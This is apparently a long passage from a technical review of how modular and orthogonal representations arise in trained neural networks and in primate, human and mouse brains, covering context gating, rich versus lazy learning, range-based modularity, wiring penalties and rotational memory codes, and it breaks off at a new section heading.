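In context A, A is 1 and B is 0, and in context B the values swap. Take x = 0.5 and y = 0.8. In context A, h₁ = ReLU(2.5) = 2.5 and h₂ = ReLU(−1.2) = 0. In context B, h₁ = ReLU(−1.5) = 0 and h₂ = ReLU(2.8) = 2.8. The readout h₁ + h₂ − 2 gives 0.5 in context A and 0.8 in context B, the correct answers. If y, the irrelevant feature in context A, drops to 0.3, the input to the second unit changes from −1.2 to −1.7, but its activity stays at zero and the readout doesn't change.

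The population activity is (2 + x, 0) in context A and (0, 2 + y) in context B, so the two tasks lie along perpendicular axes. They also use different units, which makes this explicit modularity. Each unit responds to a combination of feature and context, which is an orderly form of mixed selectivity.

Without the ReLU, the context terms would cancel and the readout would depend on x + y in both contexts. Changing the readout would not help, because a purely linear network cannot give x more weight in one context than in the other. The gate also works only over a limited range of inputs. If y were 2.5 in context A, the second unit would receive 0.5 and the answer would partly depend on y.

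With tanh units, however, equal and opposite context weights would suppress both features. An input of −2 brings a tanh unit close to its lower limit, an input of +2 brings it just as close to its upper limit, and near either limit it hardly responds to small changes. A classic 1990 model of cognitive control used S-shaped activation functions, with biases set by hand so that only the relevant units stayed in the steep middle of the curve. This dependence on the activation function fits Saha and colleagues' finding that their tanh networks separated tasks by subspace but not by unit.

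Gradient descent can produce the selective wiring on its own. When a ReLU unit is silent, small changes to its incoming weights leave its output at zero, so gradient descent doesn't change them. A unit that is silent in context B therefore learns only from context A, where x predicts the correct answer and y does not. Flesch and colleagues found that the units that ended up responding in both contexts had started with strong positive weights from both context inputs. They suggest that the random initial signs of these weights probably determine which units become specific to a task.

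### Rich and lazy learning

Each network had 100 hidden ReLU units and one output. The stimulus was a five-by-five-pixel image of a blurred blob in one of five horizontal and five vertical positions. Two other inputs gave the context. The network had to predict a reward between −2 and 2, which depended on the horizontal position in one context and the vertical position in the other. Training mixed the two contexts at random.

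Whether the gate developed depended on the size of the initial random weights into the hidden layer. If these weights are large, the hidden layer already spreads the inputs over many dimensions, and the network can solve the task mostly by adjusting its readout, which is called lazy learning. If they are small, training has to build a hidden representation suited to the task, which is called rich learning. Flesch and colleagues set the variance of the initial weights to values from 0.01 to 3.0 and trained 30 networks at each setting.

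| | Rich (0.01) | Lazy (3.0) |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of learning | Slower | Up to ten times faster |
| Tolerance to noise in the input | Higher | Lower |
| Principal components that explain 95% of the variance | 6 | 9 |
| Components needed to keep full performance | 3 | 8 |
| Arrangement of hidden activity | Mainly the relevant feature in each context, along perpendicular axes | A grid of both features in each context |

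Three components would be enough to represent the two relevant features and the context, so the rich networks' activity seems to have encoded little else of importance. In the lazy networks, the information needed for the task was spread over nearly all of the components. These networks learned fast because they had a useful code from the start, but that code also contained a lot of information the task didn't require.

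Adding a penalty on large weights also produced rich networks, even from initial weights that otherwise led to lazy ones, while changing the learning rate made little difference to the representations. Flesch and colleagues therefore treat the initial weights as a convenient way to produce different codes rather than as a model of how neurons are first connected. The form of the input also affects whether modules appear. *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy* (2025) argues that networks learn features in more varied ways than the lazy-rich division suggests.

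In networks with one hidden layer, rich learning did not go as far as placing both tasks on a single axis from low to high reward, even when Flesch and colleagues added a training target that rewarded this. Such a representation would be parallel, because x in context A and y in context B would move the activity in the same direction. Networks with two hidden layers could produce it in the second layer. The ReLU activation function may partly explain why the axes for x and y were perpendicular instead. In *Task structure and nonlinearity jointly determine learned representational geometry*, Alleman, Lindsey and Fusi (2024) found that ReLU networks with one hidden layer keep more of the structure of their inputs, while tanh networks tend to follow the structure of the target outputs.

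### What happens when units are removed

In the rich networks, up to about 60 percent of the hidden units responded in only one context. Their context weights became negatively correlated during training, as the gating account predicts, and their stimulus weights favoured the relevant feature. About 35 percent of the active units responded in both contexts and combined the two features the same way in each.

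Flesch and colleagues then silenced each group of units in the trained networks. Silencing the units that responded in both contexts did not hurt performance. Silencing the task-specific units reduced accuracy to about 70 percent, roughly what a network can achieve if it ignores the context and applies one compromise boundary to both tasks. The errors fitted this explanation, because they occurred only when the two features called for different answers. Silencing the units specific to one task harmed only that task. In lazy networks, it made no substantial difference whether they silenced the task-specific units or those that responded in both contexts.

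These lesions are good evidence that the rich networks use the gate, but they come from a network with only two tasks and a clean context signal. Cashin-Garbutt (2022) points out in *Context-dependent neural codes*, an article for the Sainsbury Wellcome Centre, that a brain would run out of neurons if it gave every task a completely different set. Overlapping populations with orthogonal subspaces are also limited, because N neurons provide at most N directions at right angles to one another.

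Flesch and colleagues also trained a deep image network on pictures in which a coloured frame indicated the context. Under rich learning, its early layers represented both features in a grid, its intermediate layers had orthogonal representations, and its deep layers had parallel ones. A network can therefore extract a simple context cue by itself. It is not yet known how the brain does this, especially when it has to infer the context from recent events.

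### Brain scans of people sorting trees

Of the 32 participants in the human study, 31 provided usable scans and 30 provided complete behavioural data. They saw pictures of trees that varied across five levels of leaf density and five of branch density. A blue or orange frame indicated one of two gardens, and participants decided whether to plant the tree there. Success depended on leaf density in one garden and branch density in the other, which participants had to learn from rewards and penalties. Accuracy rose from 64 percent in a first test to 88 percent in the scanner.

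The researchers used functional magnetic resonance imaging, which tracks changes in blood oxygen as an indirect sign of neural activity. They measured how much activity patterns differed between all 50 combinations of leaves, branches and garden, then compared the results with seven candidate arrangements. The orthogonal arrangement fitted best in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, the posterior parietal cortex and the mid-cingulate cortex. The early visual cortex mainly reflected branch density, whichever garden the participant was judging. People whose scans fitted the orthogonal arrangement better made choices that followed the two correct boundaries more closely, with rank correlations between 0.27 and 0.38 in the three regions.

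This supports the rich account at the level of subspaces. We cannot tell from it whether different neurons serve the two gardens, because each point in a scan averages over many neurons. The irrelevant feature may also have been weakened rather than removed. When the researchers trained a classifier on a feature in the garden where it mattered and tested it in the other garden, its success in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex had a p-value of 0.028. That missed the corrected threshold of 0.0125, but it is hardly evidence that no information remained.

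The number of dimensions gave a less clear result. Rich networks had fewer dimensions than lazy ones, but the prefrontal and parietal regions needed 15 to 19 components to explain 95 percent of the variance, compared with nine in the early visual cortex. Flesch and colleagues point out that two components were enough to detect the orthogonal arrangement and that more than six brought no measurable benefit, so the task-related part of the activity seems to be low-dimensional. The remaining components could be noise or signals unrelated to the task, which makes the total count weak evidence for either regime.

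The participants' main training also presented one garden at a time, whereas the networks were trained on mixed trials. The simulations therefore model the final representation more than how people acquired it. A later model from the same line of work added Hebbian learning, which strengthens connections between units that are active together, to handle tasks learned in sequence.

### Recordings from two monkeys

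To examine individual neurons, Flesch and colleagues reanalysed the monkey recordings in which Wang's group had found one broad peak of fractional task variance. The recordings came from two monkeys, labelled A and F, in Mante, Sussillo and colleagues' *Context-dependent computation by recurrent dynamics in prefrontal cortex* (2013).

Only monkey A clearly showed the orthogonal pattern. About 65 percent of its significantly responsive units were selective for colour in the colour task or for motion in the motion task, with a strong bias toward colour. In monkey F, an arrangement based on colour alone fitted best, and the neurons were only weakly sensitive to motion even when the monkey had to judge it. Mante and colleagues had already found that they could not separate colour-related activity from choice-related activity in this monkey.

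The high share of selective units in monkey A is compatible with the broad peak because the two analyses measure different things. Flesch and colleagues counted a unit as task-specific if only the relevant feature significantly affected its responses. Such a unit can still vary somewhat in the other task, and fractional task variance includes that variation. They also used only the period from 300 to 600 milliseconds after the stimulus appeared.

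The choice of period matters because the original study found no sign that the irrelevant feature is filtered out before the prefrontal cortex adds up the evidence. Aoi, Mante and Pillow (2020), in *Prefrontal cortex exhibits multi-dimensional dynamic encoding during decision-making*, likewise found both relevant and irrelevant sensory information, in a code that changed over time. Flesch and colleagues also found that monkey A's activity resembled a grid of both features early in the trial, and that the orthogonal pattern emerged later.

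They explain the change by adding recurrent connections to the gate. Each unit feeds its activity back to itself and so adds up its input over time, while the context inhibits the units for the irrelevant feature. Suppose both features have a strength of 1 and the inhibition is 0.4. The relevant total grows by 1 per unit of time and the irrelevant total by 0.6, so both are present at first. When the stimulus ends, the relevant total stays constant, but the inhibition continues and drives the irrelevant total toward zero.

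This model reproduces the time course, but Flesch and colleagues set its weights by hand, so it doesn't show that training would produce the same solution. The evidence from trained recurrent networks is mixed. The review *Continual task learning in natural and artificial agents* (2022) describes networks in which context-dependent decisions led to task-specific representations like those of rich feedforward networks. But neither groups of units nor rotated subspaces gave a double dissociation in the motion and colour networks of Saha and colleagues.

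### High-dimensional codes and the effect of training

An influential view of the prefrontal cortex seems to contradict this. In *The importance of mixed selectivity in complex cognitive tasks*, Rigotti, Barak and colleagues (2013) found prefrontal neurons with mixed selectivity, which respond to combinations of task variables. If these combinations are varied and nonlinear, the population activity fills many dimensions, and a linear readout can separate the conditions in almost any way. Such a code is useful for many tasks without being specialised for any, like the hidden layer of a lazy network. The number of dimensions dropped when the animals made errors, which suggests that they relied on the high-dimensional code.

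Flesch and colleagues propose that both low-dimensional and high-dimensional codes occur, depending on the task and the training. A low-dimensional code may suit tasks such as sorting trees, where every picture is new but the same two features always matter. A high-dimensional code may suit the recall of a few unrelated images, where there is little to generalise. They suggest that long training or a lack of instructions could also favour structured codes, but their study did not vary the training. Their simulations also do not show which regime generalises better, since tolerance to noise is a different property from success on new stimuli.

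*Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex* (Wójcik, Stroud and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of the role of training. The researchers recorded 376 prefrontal neurons in two macaques, starting from the first session of a new task. The animals saw a colour and then a shape, and only the combination predicted a reward. For instance, blue with a square and green with a diamond were rewarded, but blue with a diamond and green with a square were not. At first, the neurons' preferences for colour, shape and their combination were indistinguishable from a random mixture. By the last stage, the code had fewer dimensions and the neurons mainly signalled the combination, while information about colour and shape on their own had declined.

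When the researchers introduced two new colours with the same meanings, the activity again passed through a randomly mixed stage before it became structured. With learning, a classifier trained on the meaning of the old colours also became more accurate on the new ones. This supports the idea that long training simplifies the code, and it links the simpler code to generalisation. However, the electrodes moved between sessions, so the study compares different samples of neurons and does not follow individual cells.

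Human studies also suggest that the neural code depends on the task and on practice. In *Task structure tailors the geometry of neural representations*, Bhandari, Keglovits and colleagues (2024) found that when people learned categories defined by combinations of features, the code within each category was high-dimensional. When the relevant feature depended on the context, the code within each context was low-dimensional and compressed irrelevant information. In *The effects of task similarity during representation learning*, Menghi, Johnston and colleagues (2025) found that representations of two similar tasks moved apart with practice.

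It is less certain what happens when the brain must keep several conflicting tasks ready. Wójcik and colleagues taught macaques a single rule, and the width of the shapes never mattered. They suggest that switching between conflicting tasks could instead favour a high-dimensional code, which would preserve flexibility and prevent interference. Flesch and colleagues found compression even when tasks conflicted, but with only two tasks and after long training.

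## When training produces separate modules and when it does not

Johnston and Fusi examined how a network's code depends on the form in which it receives a stimulus and the number of decisions it must make about that stimulus. These two conditions may explain why codes differ so much between experiments.

### The form of the input and the number of tasks

Johnston and Fusi described each stimulus by three features that mattered for the decisions and four that never did, each with two possible values. Two further inputs gave the context. In the simplest form, each variable moved the input along its own direction, so red objects had something in common whatever their shape. At the other extreme, every combination of values had its own direction, so a red square was no more similar to a red circle than to a green circle. Intermediate inputs blended the two forms.

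The input went to 200 hidden ReLU units and from there to one output per task. Each task was a yes-or-no question with a different, randomly chosen rule in each context, and the network answered all its questions about a stimulus at once. The result depended on both conditions:

| Input | One task per context | Ten tasks per context |
|---|---|---|
| Each variable has its own direction | Explicit modularity | Explicit modularity |
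| Each combination has its own direction | No modularity | Implicit modularity |

More tasks favour separation by context because they can rule out other ways of splitting the stimuli. Suppose the correct answer in one task is x in context A and y in context B, where x and y are each −1 or +1. Splitting the stimuli by context solves the task, because the answer is linear within each context. Splitting them by x also works. When x is +1, the answer is +1 unless the context is B and y is −1. When x is −1, the answer is −1 unless the context is B and y is +1. A linear readout can compute both rules. A second task, in which the answer is y in context A and −y in context B, rules out splitting by x. With x fixed, the answer is an exclusive-or of y and context, which no linear readout can compute.

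Johnston and Fusi calculated how many such alternatives remain if each rule depends on a single feature. With three features, each alternative has a two-thirds chance of remaining possible after each added task, so P tasks leave 3 × (2/3)ᴾ alternatives on average. This average falls from 2 after one task to about 0.05 after ten, while splitting by context always remains possible.

This doesn't explain why simple inputs lead to explicit modules even with one task. Johnston and Fusi attribute that to the speed of learning. They divided blended inputs into their simple and mixed parts and trained networks on each part alone. In networks trained on the full input, modules began to disappear at about the point where the mixed part became faster to learn from than the simple part. Irrelevant features multiply the combinations and so slow learning from the mixed part. As expected, when more of them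 were added, modules persisted with more strongly mixed inputs.

With fully mixed inputs, a linear readout can answer every question directly from the input, so the network doesn't need to split the problem. The structure of the hidden activity then depends on the required answers. For one task, the answers vary along one dimension. By Johnston and Fusi's formula, they fill 4 dimensions for ten tasks and approach 6 (three features in each of two contexts) as the number of tasks grows. With enough tasks, the answers occupy different subspaces in the two contexts, and so does the hidden activity.

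The size of the initial weights mattered less than one might expect from the work of Flesch and colleagues. When Johnston and Fusi varied the standard deviation of these weights from 0.001 to 0.8, the amount of mixing needed to remove explicit modules changed, but the overall pattern stayed the same.

Johnston and Fusi extend the claim from context-dependent behaviour to complex behaviour in general in *When and why modular representations emerge*, a revised version of the preprint. *Task-structured Modularity Emerges in Artificial Networks and Aligns with Brain Architecture* also found that recurrent networks were more modular after training on several tasks than after training on one.

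However, training on more tasks does not necessarily produce more separation if the tasks are compatible. In the networks of *A neural circuit framework for economic choice*, four of the five choice tasks used largely overlapping subspaces while the network received the task cue. After training, the cue was mostly redundant for these four. The remaining task presented offers one after the other, so it needed memory, and its subspace was nearly orthogonal to the others. By contrast, Johnston and Fusi drew the rules for their two contexts independently, so the contexts usually conflicted.

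### How many dimensions each code needs

A modular code needs one direction for each feature in each context, plus one for the context itself, which makes 2D + 1 directions for two contexts and D features. A fully unstructured code gives every combination its own direction, so each added feature doubles the number of directions. The table gives the participation ratio for each code, assuming that the first and last codes spread their variance equally over their directions.

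| Code | 10 features and a context | 20 features and a context |
|---|---|---|
| Modular | 21 | 41 |
| Every pair of variables | 24 | 46 |
| Every combination of all variables | 2,047 | 2,097,151 |

A fully unstructured code for 20 features would need about two million units, because a network can't have more dimensions than units. But such a code would let a linear readout learn any way of sorting the stimuli into two groups.

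The pair code in the middle row weakens the case for modules, though. It responds to every pair of variables and has no special subspaces for the contexts, yet it is enough for context-dependent tasks. Its participation ratio also grows linearly, only slightly faster than that of the modular code. But the participation ratio gives little weight to directions with low variance, and the total number of directions the pair code uses grows with the square of the number of variables, from 66 to 231 in this example. Economy therefore rules out the fully unstructured code when there are many features, but it favours modules over the pair code less strongly.

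### Which new tasks and contexts each network learns faster

Johnston and Fusi then trained the networks further, either on a new task in the two familiar contexts or on a third context. The new task was easier for networks that had already learned many tasks, and for those with simple inputs. When the third context had the same rules as one of the old ones, networks with simple inputs and modular codes learned it faster. When its rules were new and random, networks with fully mixed inputs and unstructured codes were faster, although this result varied more with the number of earlier tasks.

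In another test, one irrelevant feature stayed constant during training and then changed. Networks with simple inputs performed much better than those with mixed inputs, regardless of how many tasks they had learned. When an irrelevant feature changes, mixed inputs represent the relevant features along different directions, so what the network has learned no longer applies.

It is hard to tell how much of this is due to the modules, because Johnston and Fusi produced different hidden codes by changing the input, which also affects learning directly. The speed of learning a related context depended mainly on the form of the input. A cleaner test would compare modular and unstructured networks that receive the same input.

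### Variables that can take their extreme values together

Johnston and Fusi's modules separate contexts. Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues worked out when a network represents two variables in separate units, in *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations* (2024). Their theory concerns a linear network whose activity must let a readout recover the input variables exactly. Activity can't be negative, and the network minimises an energy cost, the sum of its squared activities and weights.

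Suppose two uncorrelated variables, s₁ and s₂, each range from −1 to 1 with an average of zero. If separate units store them, each unit needs an offset of 1 to keep its activity from going negative. A mixed unit has activity s₁ + s₂ + b, and if both variables can be −1 at once, its offset b must be 2. The separate units use less energy, because the energy due to the variation is the same either way and the squared offsets add up to 1² + 1² = 2 for the separate units, compared with 2² = 4 for the mixed one.

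If the variables can never both be extreme, because |s₁| + |s₂| is at most 1, their lowest possible sum is −1 and the mixed unit needs an offset of only 1. Its penalty is then 1, compared with 2 for two separate units. For this mixture, mixing has the lower penalty as long as the lowest sum is above −√2, or about −1.41.

The general condition is that

(min w·s)² + Σ wⱼwₖ⟨sⱼsₖ⟩ > Σ (wⱼ min sⱼ)²

for every set of weights w that mixes variables. The first sum runs over all pairs of different variables, and ⟨sⱼsₖ⟩ is the average of their product. Each variable has its mean subtracted and its sign chosen so that its lowest value is no further from zero than its highest. The left side is the cost of a mixed unit and the right side that of separate units, leaving out the terms they share. If any mixture violates the inequality, the cheapest code contains mixed units.

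A drawing shows whether the condition holds. For the two variables above, a circle of radius 1 must fit inside the smallest convex shape that contains all the data. The circle fits when all combinations occur and the shape is a square, but not when |s₁| + |s₂| is at most 1 and the shape is a diamond. If the variables are correlated, the circle becomes an ellipse.

Statistical independence is therefore sufficient for separation but not necessary. Two strongly correlated variables can still get separate units if their extreme combinations sometimes occur. Because the theory requires exact recovery, one very rare data point can determine the outcome. When Dorrell and colleagues allowed small errors, very improbable points no longer had an effect.

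The theory covers linear networks, but experiments with nonlinear ones followed the same trend. In one experiment, a ReLU network received an image with a single lit pixel and output which of nine regions the pixel was in and where it was within that region. With penalties on activity and weights, the network used separate units for the two answers. Removing extreme combinations from the training data made the units increasingly mixed. Removing the diagonal combinations did not, and correlations that kept every combination possible had less effect than removing the extreme ones. Without the biological constraints, the network did not separate the answers even when they were independent. Recurrent ReLU networks trained to imitate other networks also mixed variables when the extreme combinations were missing.

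Dorrell and colleagues also used the condition to explain two conflicting sets of recordings from the entorhinal cortex, a brain area involved in navigation. In one experiment, grid cells, which fire at regularly spaced locations, still signalled only position when the experimenters added rewards. In the other, they responded to both position and reward. The first experiment included periods with rewards in random places, so every combination of position and reward could occur, while the second kept the possible reward locations fixed throughout the day. A model network kept separate units for position and reward as long as some of its training rooms had random rewards, and mixed the two in the same units when none did. The explanation fits the recordings, but other differences between the experiments could also account for them. An earlier version of the work, *Modularity in Biologically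 Inspired Representations Depends on Task Variable Range Independence*, applied the same idea to prefrontal memories, which occupy orthogonal subspaces in some experiments and not in others.

The condition also matters for interpreting mixed selectivity. In one simulation, each unit tracked one of three objects whose positions were correlated. When the analysis included only two of the objects, the units tracking the third appeared to have mixed selectivity.

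### Where the range condition and the context results conflict

The two theories define modules differently. Johnston and Fusi would assign a unit that signals x only in context A to that context's module, while Dorrell and colleagues would call it mixed because it depends on both x and the context.

The theories can also lead to opposite predictions. Let s₁ equal x in context A and zero in context B, and let s₂ equal y in context B and zero in context A. Because one of the two is always zero, they are never extreme together, and the smallest convex shape around their values is the diamond from the example. The range condition therefore favours mixing them, whereas Johnston and Fusi's networks developed separate units when the inputs were simple.

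The context gate removes much of this conflict. In the linear theory, a unit for x needs its offset of 1 in both contexts, even when it carries no signal. A ReLU unit can output zero in the other context, where it then uses no energy. Two gated units therefore use as much energy on average as one mixed unit, so energy use favours neither mixing nor separation. Something else, such as the speed of learning, has to explain why the modules form. Johnston and Fusi's networks had no energy penalty in any case.

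### Why the activation function matters

The experiments on twenty tasks did not explain why rectified tanh units rarely form clusters. Alleman, Lindsey and Fusi's analysis of learning suggests that the cause is the upper limit on the units' activity.

Alleman and colleagues trained networks with one hidden layer to sort four groups of inputs into two classes. In a simplified form of training with fixed output weights, each input x changes a hidden unit's incoming weights w by an amount proportional to

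error × f′(w·x) × x

where f′ is the slope of the activation function at the unit's current input. A steep slope means that the unit learns a lot from that example.

Suppose two inputs belong to the same class, and a unit receives a total of 1 from the first and −0.5 from the second. A ReLU has a slope of 1 for the first and 0 for the second, so the unit learns only from the input it already responds to. Small initial random differences therefore grow into specialisation. For tanh, the slopes are 0.42 and 0.79, so the unit learns more from the second input, to which it responds more weakly. This evens out its responses, and it ends up signalling the class the inputs share.

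Alleman and colleagues altered the ReLU to find out which property of the function was responsible. When they capped its output at 1, the networks behaved almost exactly like tanh networks, even though the function was still flat below zero. Shifting the ReLU so that it was linear around zero had only a modest effect. The decisive property was levelling off at both ends, which rectified tanh also does. This analysis explains why single units don't specialise but doesn't rule out separation across the population, so it is compatible with Saha and colleagues' finding that tanh networks can separate tasks by subspace.

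The resemblance between sigmoid and ReLU networks is harder to explain, because a sigmoid, like tanh, levels off at both ends. In *Single-unit activations confer inductive biases for emergent circuit solutions to cognitive tasks*, Tolmachev and Engel traced the resemblance to the circuits the networks used for a context-dependent decision. In sigmoid and ReLU networks, the context inhibited the units for the irrelevant stimulus, whereas in tanh networks it pushed the units for the relevant and irrelevant stimuli to opposite limits.

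The tanh solution works because the stimulus inputs were never negative. If the context contributes −2 to the relevant unit and +2 to the irrelevant one, a stimulus of 2 raises the relevant unit's activity from −0.96 to 0, but the irrelevant unit's only from 0.96 to almost 1. Irrelevant stimuli stronger than any in training had no effect on the tanh networks' choices, but in ReLU and sigmoid networks they overcame the inhibition and biased the choices.

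One possible reason for the discrepancy is that Tolmachev and Engel penalised activity during training. A sigmoid unit is silent at its lower limit, so the penalty may keep it near that limit, where it behaves much like a ReLU, whereas a tanh unit is strongly active at both limits. This is a guess. The resemblance between sigmoid and ReLU networks also depended on the task, since in two simpler tasks sigmoid networks often differed from ReLU networks as much as from tanh networks.

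### A cost on connections

A penalty on energy use can favour modules, and so can a penalty on connections. In *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks*, Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026) trained a network with three layers of 300 ReLU units to calculate a + b, ab, a², b² and a(a + b) from the same binary numbers. They added a penalty on the weights, then silenced the weights one at a time to see which calculations each affected.

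In the experiment, an L1 penalty produced compact groups of weights that mainly served one calculation, while an L2 penalty did this much less. L1 adds up the absolute values of the weights, and L2 adds up their squares. Replacing a weight of 1 with two weights of 0.5 leaves the L1 penalty at 1 but halves the L2 penalty, so L2 favours spreading a computation over many connections. L1 also keeps pushing small weights towards zero with the same force, while the push from L2 weakens as they shrink.

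Shi and colleagues scored each weight's specialisation by how strongly its importance was concentrated on one calculation. In the deepest of the three blocks of weights they scored, the median was 0.28 without a penalty and 0.88 with a fairly strong L1 penalty. The first block remained largely shared. The network's design partly explains the result for the deepest block, because each calculation had its own outputs and weights close to separate outputs can specialise more easily. But the unpenalised network also had separate outputs, so the penalty must have contributed.

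This is consistent with the range theory, even though all the penalties in that theory are squared. Separation there comes from the penalty on activity combined with the ban on negative values, and the strength of the weight penalty does not affect the condition for it. Squared penalties on activity and on weights can therefore have quite different effects.

### Wiring length and modules in space

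None of these penalties depends on where a unit is located. In an ordinary network, swapping the positions of two units along with all their connections changes nothing, so nothing makes units that work together end up next to each other.

Liu, Khona and colleagues (2023), in *Growing Brains*, changed this by placing 400 recurrent units on a square grid and training them on the same twenty tasks as Wang's group. Their penalty was

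λ(Σ|W| + A Σ d|W|)

where d is the distance between two connected units, λ sets the overall strength and A the importance of distance. The first sum is an L1 penalty on all the network's weights and offsets, and the second covers only the recurrent connections. With A = 1, a connection of weight 0.5 costs 0.55 over a distance of 0.1 and 0.9 over a distance of 0.8. Gradient descent can shorten the wiring only by changing weights, so the method also swaps pairs of units when that lowers the cost.

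Liu and colleagues identified clusters of units by task variance, then tested whether the units in each cluster also lay close together on the grid by comparing the layout with 10,000 random rearrangements of the important units. Only networks trained with the distance penalty and swapping were clearly more clustered in space than chance. Networks trained with plain L1 or no penalty also had functional clusters, but the units in each were scattered across the grid. Functional clusters can therefore form without a distance penalty, which agrees with Johnston and Fusi, but something like that penalty is needed to group their units in space.

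The spatial networks still performed well, with only about 100 important units. Most strong connections were short, but a second group of fairly strong ones spanned a distance of about 0.6 and probably linked different modules. The spatial grouping also appeared with 84 harder tasks. Liu and colleagues located the clusters of similar units but did not silence them to test whether each was necessary for particular tasks.

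Later work added other constraints. *Spatial embedding promotes a specific form of modularity with low entropy* (2024) penalised both distance and communication between units and included networks of spiking units, which send brief pulses as neurons do. *Harnessing cortical geometry, wiring, and function as inductive biases* (2026) replaced the artificial grid with positions and connections measured in real cortex.

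Short connections appear to explain only part of the brain's modular structure. *Constraints and spandrels of interareal connectomes* compared the modules of real wiring diagrams with those of model networks that have unrealistically short wiring. On a scale where 1 means identical modules, the agreement was 0.68 for the mouse and 0.62 for the fly, while benchmark models reached 0.84 for both. The short-wired models did best on well-separated modules near the edge of the brain and worst on intertwined central ones.

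Béna and Goodman (2021), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, found that building a network with clear structural modules did not in general guarantee that the modules would specialise in separate functions.

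## Rotating a stimulus into memory so that new input does not overwrite it

Interference can also arise within a single task. Suppose a monkey has to remember the direction of some moving dots while other dots move across the same part of the screen. Both stimuli reach the memory units through the same connections, so the second direction can overwrite the first. The network could avoid this by changing the pattern that stores the first direction until it is orthogonal to the pattern that new input produces. Neuroscientists call this a rotation of the code. Most of the evidence for it comes from memories within one task, and very little from separate tasks.

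### Sound and memory in the auditory cortex of mice

Libby and Buschman, in *Rotational Dynamics Reduce Interference Between Sensory and Memory Representations*, recorded 522 neurons in the auditory cortex of seven mice. On each of four days, the mice heard 1,500 sequences of four chords and did not have to respond. Each chord lasted 100 milliseconds, with 75 milliseconds between chords. The numbers here come from the 2019 preprint, and a journal version followed in 2021.

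Each sequence began with either chords A and B or chords X and Y. In 68 percent of the sequences, the third chord was C after AB and C* after XY. In 20 percent the two were swapped, so the third chord was unexpected. In the remaining 12 percent it was a mixture of C and C*, and the analysis left these sequences out. Every sequence ended with the same chord, D.

The researchers trained a linear classifier to tell A from X using neural activity during the first chord. The direction along which it separates them is the A/X sensory axis. They found the C/C* sensory axis in the same way from activity during the third chord. On the first day the two axes were 94 degrees apart. By the fourth day the angle had fallen to 77 degrees, so chords that usually occurred together now evoked more similar neural activity.

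Because of this alignment, hearing A now also moved the activity towards C, which amounts to a useful prediction, but hearing C also moved the activity towards A. With the axes 77 degrees apart, about 22 percent of a movement along one shows up on the other. When a mouse heard X and Y and then unexpectedly C, the reading on the A/X sensory axis reversed from X to A. On the fourth day this false reading had a strength of 0.16, half the 0.32 that the first chord produced while it was playing.

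The auditory cortex still held the correct information. Libby and Buschman trained another classifier to tell A sequences from X sequences, this time using activity during the third chord. This gave a different direction, the A/X memory axis, which lay 94 degrees from the C/C* sensory axis on the fourth day. An unexpected third chord did not reverse the reading on the memory axis. This axis carried little information about A and X while those chords were playing, so the cortex seems to have moved the information from the sensory axis to the memory axis within about a third of a second.

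The angle of 94 degrees is weak evidence by itself, because the 522 neurons average about 130 per day, and two random directions among 130 neurons typically lie within about 5 degrees of a right angle. A and X also occurred equally often with C and C* in the training data, so a classifier could do best by choosing a direction that ignores the third chord, like the slanted readout that cancels another task's signal. The contrast between the two axes is more informative, because experience drew the A/X sensory axis towards the C/C* axis while the memory axis stayed near a right angle to it.

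### Stable and switching neurons

To find out how the code changes, Libby and Buschman grouped the neurons by whether their preference for A or X changed during the sequence. About 68 percent were stable, meaning they kept their preference. The other 32 percent were switching neurons. A switching neuron that fired more for A during the first chord fired more in X sequences by the third. Many neurons in both groups had only weak preferences. With those excluded, the stable group made up 40 percent of all neurons and the switching group 13 percent. Both groups were larger than would be expected if each neuron's preferences for the first and second chords were unrelated.

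Both groups contributed to both axes. The stable neurons had an average classifier weight of 0.18 on the sensory axis and 0.17 on the memory axis, while the switching neurons averaged 0.14 and −0.12. The change of sign follows almost directly from how the researchers defined the groups. The size of the weights does not, and it is evidence against the idea that some neurons represent the current sound while others remember the previous one. The separation between sensation and memory here is therefore closer to implicit than to explicit modularity.

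Four neurons are enough to show the geometry. Let each number be the difference between a neuron's activity for A and for X. During the first chord, the differences are

(1, 1, 1, 1)

and after the last two neurons switch, they are

(1, 1, −1, −1).

The dot product is 1 + 1 − 1 − 1 = 0, so the code has turned by 90 degrees. If a new chord raises all four neurons by the same amount k, the reading along the memory axis changes by k + k − k − k = 0. The same chord would have changed the reading along the original axis by 4k.

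The code can turn gradually. Suppose the last two differences fall smoothly from 1 to −1. When they reach zero, the code is (1, 1, 0, 0) and has turned by 45 degrees. It is also weaker then, because only two neurons carry it.

In general, suppose that N neurons are equally selective and a fraction f of them switch. The unchanged neurons contribute N(1 − f) to the dot product and the switched ones −Nf. Dividing the sum by N, the product of the two vectors' lengths, gives

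cos θ = 1 − 2f

where θ is the angle by which the code turns. Switching none of the neurons leaves it at 0 degrees, switching a quarter turns it by 60 degrees, and switching half turns it by 90. If all of them switched, the code would turn by 180 degrees and be back on its original line with the signs reversed, where new input could overwrite it again.

According to the formula, the proportions in the mouse data cannot explain a right angle by themselves. With f = 0.32, the code turns by only 69 degrees. Counting only the clearly selective neurons, f is 13/53 and the angle is 59 degrees. But real neurons are not equally selective. If each neuron's selectivity stays equally strong over time, f becomes the switching neurons' share of the total squared selectivity, so a minority of strongly selective neurons can have a large effect. Neurons that lose their preference or gain one later also bring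 the angle closer to 90 degrees, because they lengthen one of the vectors without adding to the dot product.

### Why the mechanism is efficient

Libby and Buschman also built a computational model to compare this mechanism with other ways of producing orthogonal codes. According to Quanta Magazine's *The Brain Rotates Memories to Save Them From New Sensations* (2021), combining stable and switching neurons required fewer neurons and less energy than the alternatives.

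A simple count, separate from their model, suggests why using the same neurons for both the sound and the memory saves energy. Suppose the activity of each of 100 neurons differs by 1 between A and X. The two activity patterns are then √100 = 10 apart, both during the sound and in memory. If 50 of the neurons handled only the sound and the other 50 only the memory, the patterns would be about 7.1 apart in each group, and noise would blur them more easily. Restoring the distance of 10 in each group would take 200 neurons in total, and the extra 100 would presumably use more energy.

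Giving every neuron a new random preference would also reuse the whole population, and about half the neurons would switch by chance. However, the resulting angle would be less reliable in small groups. With 16 neurons, it would typically differ from 90 degrees by about 14, whereas switching exactly half of them always gives a right angle.

What the memory does for the mouse is less clear, because the animals had no task and the researchers did not silence any neurons. The best hint that the brain uses the memory is that, on the fourth day, a stronger memory signal just before the third chord correlated with a stronger response to that chord when it was unexpected.

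### A network that remembers two lines

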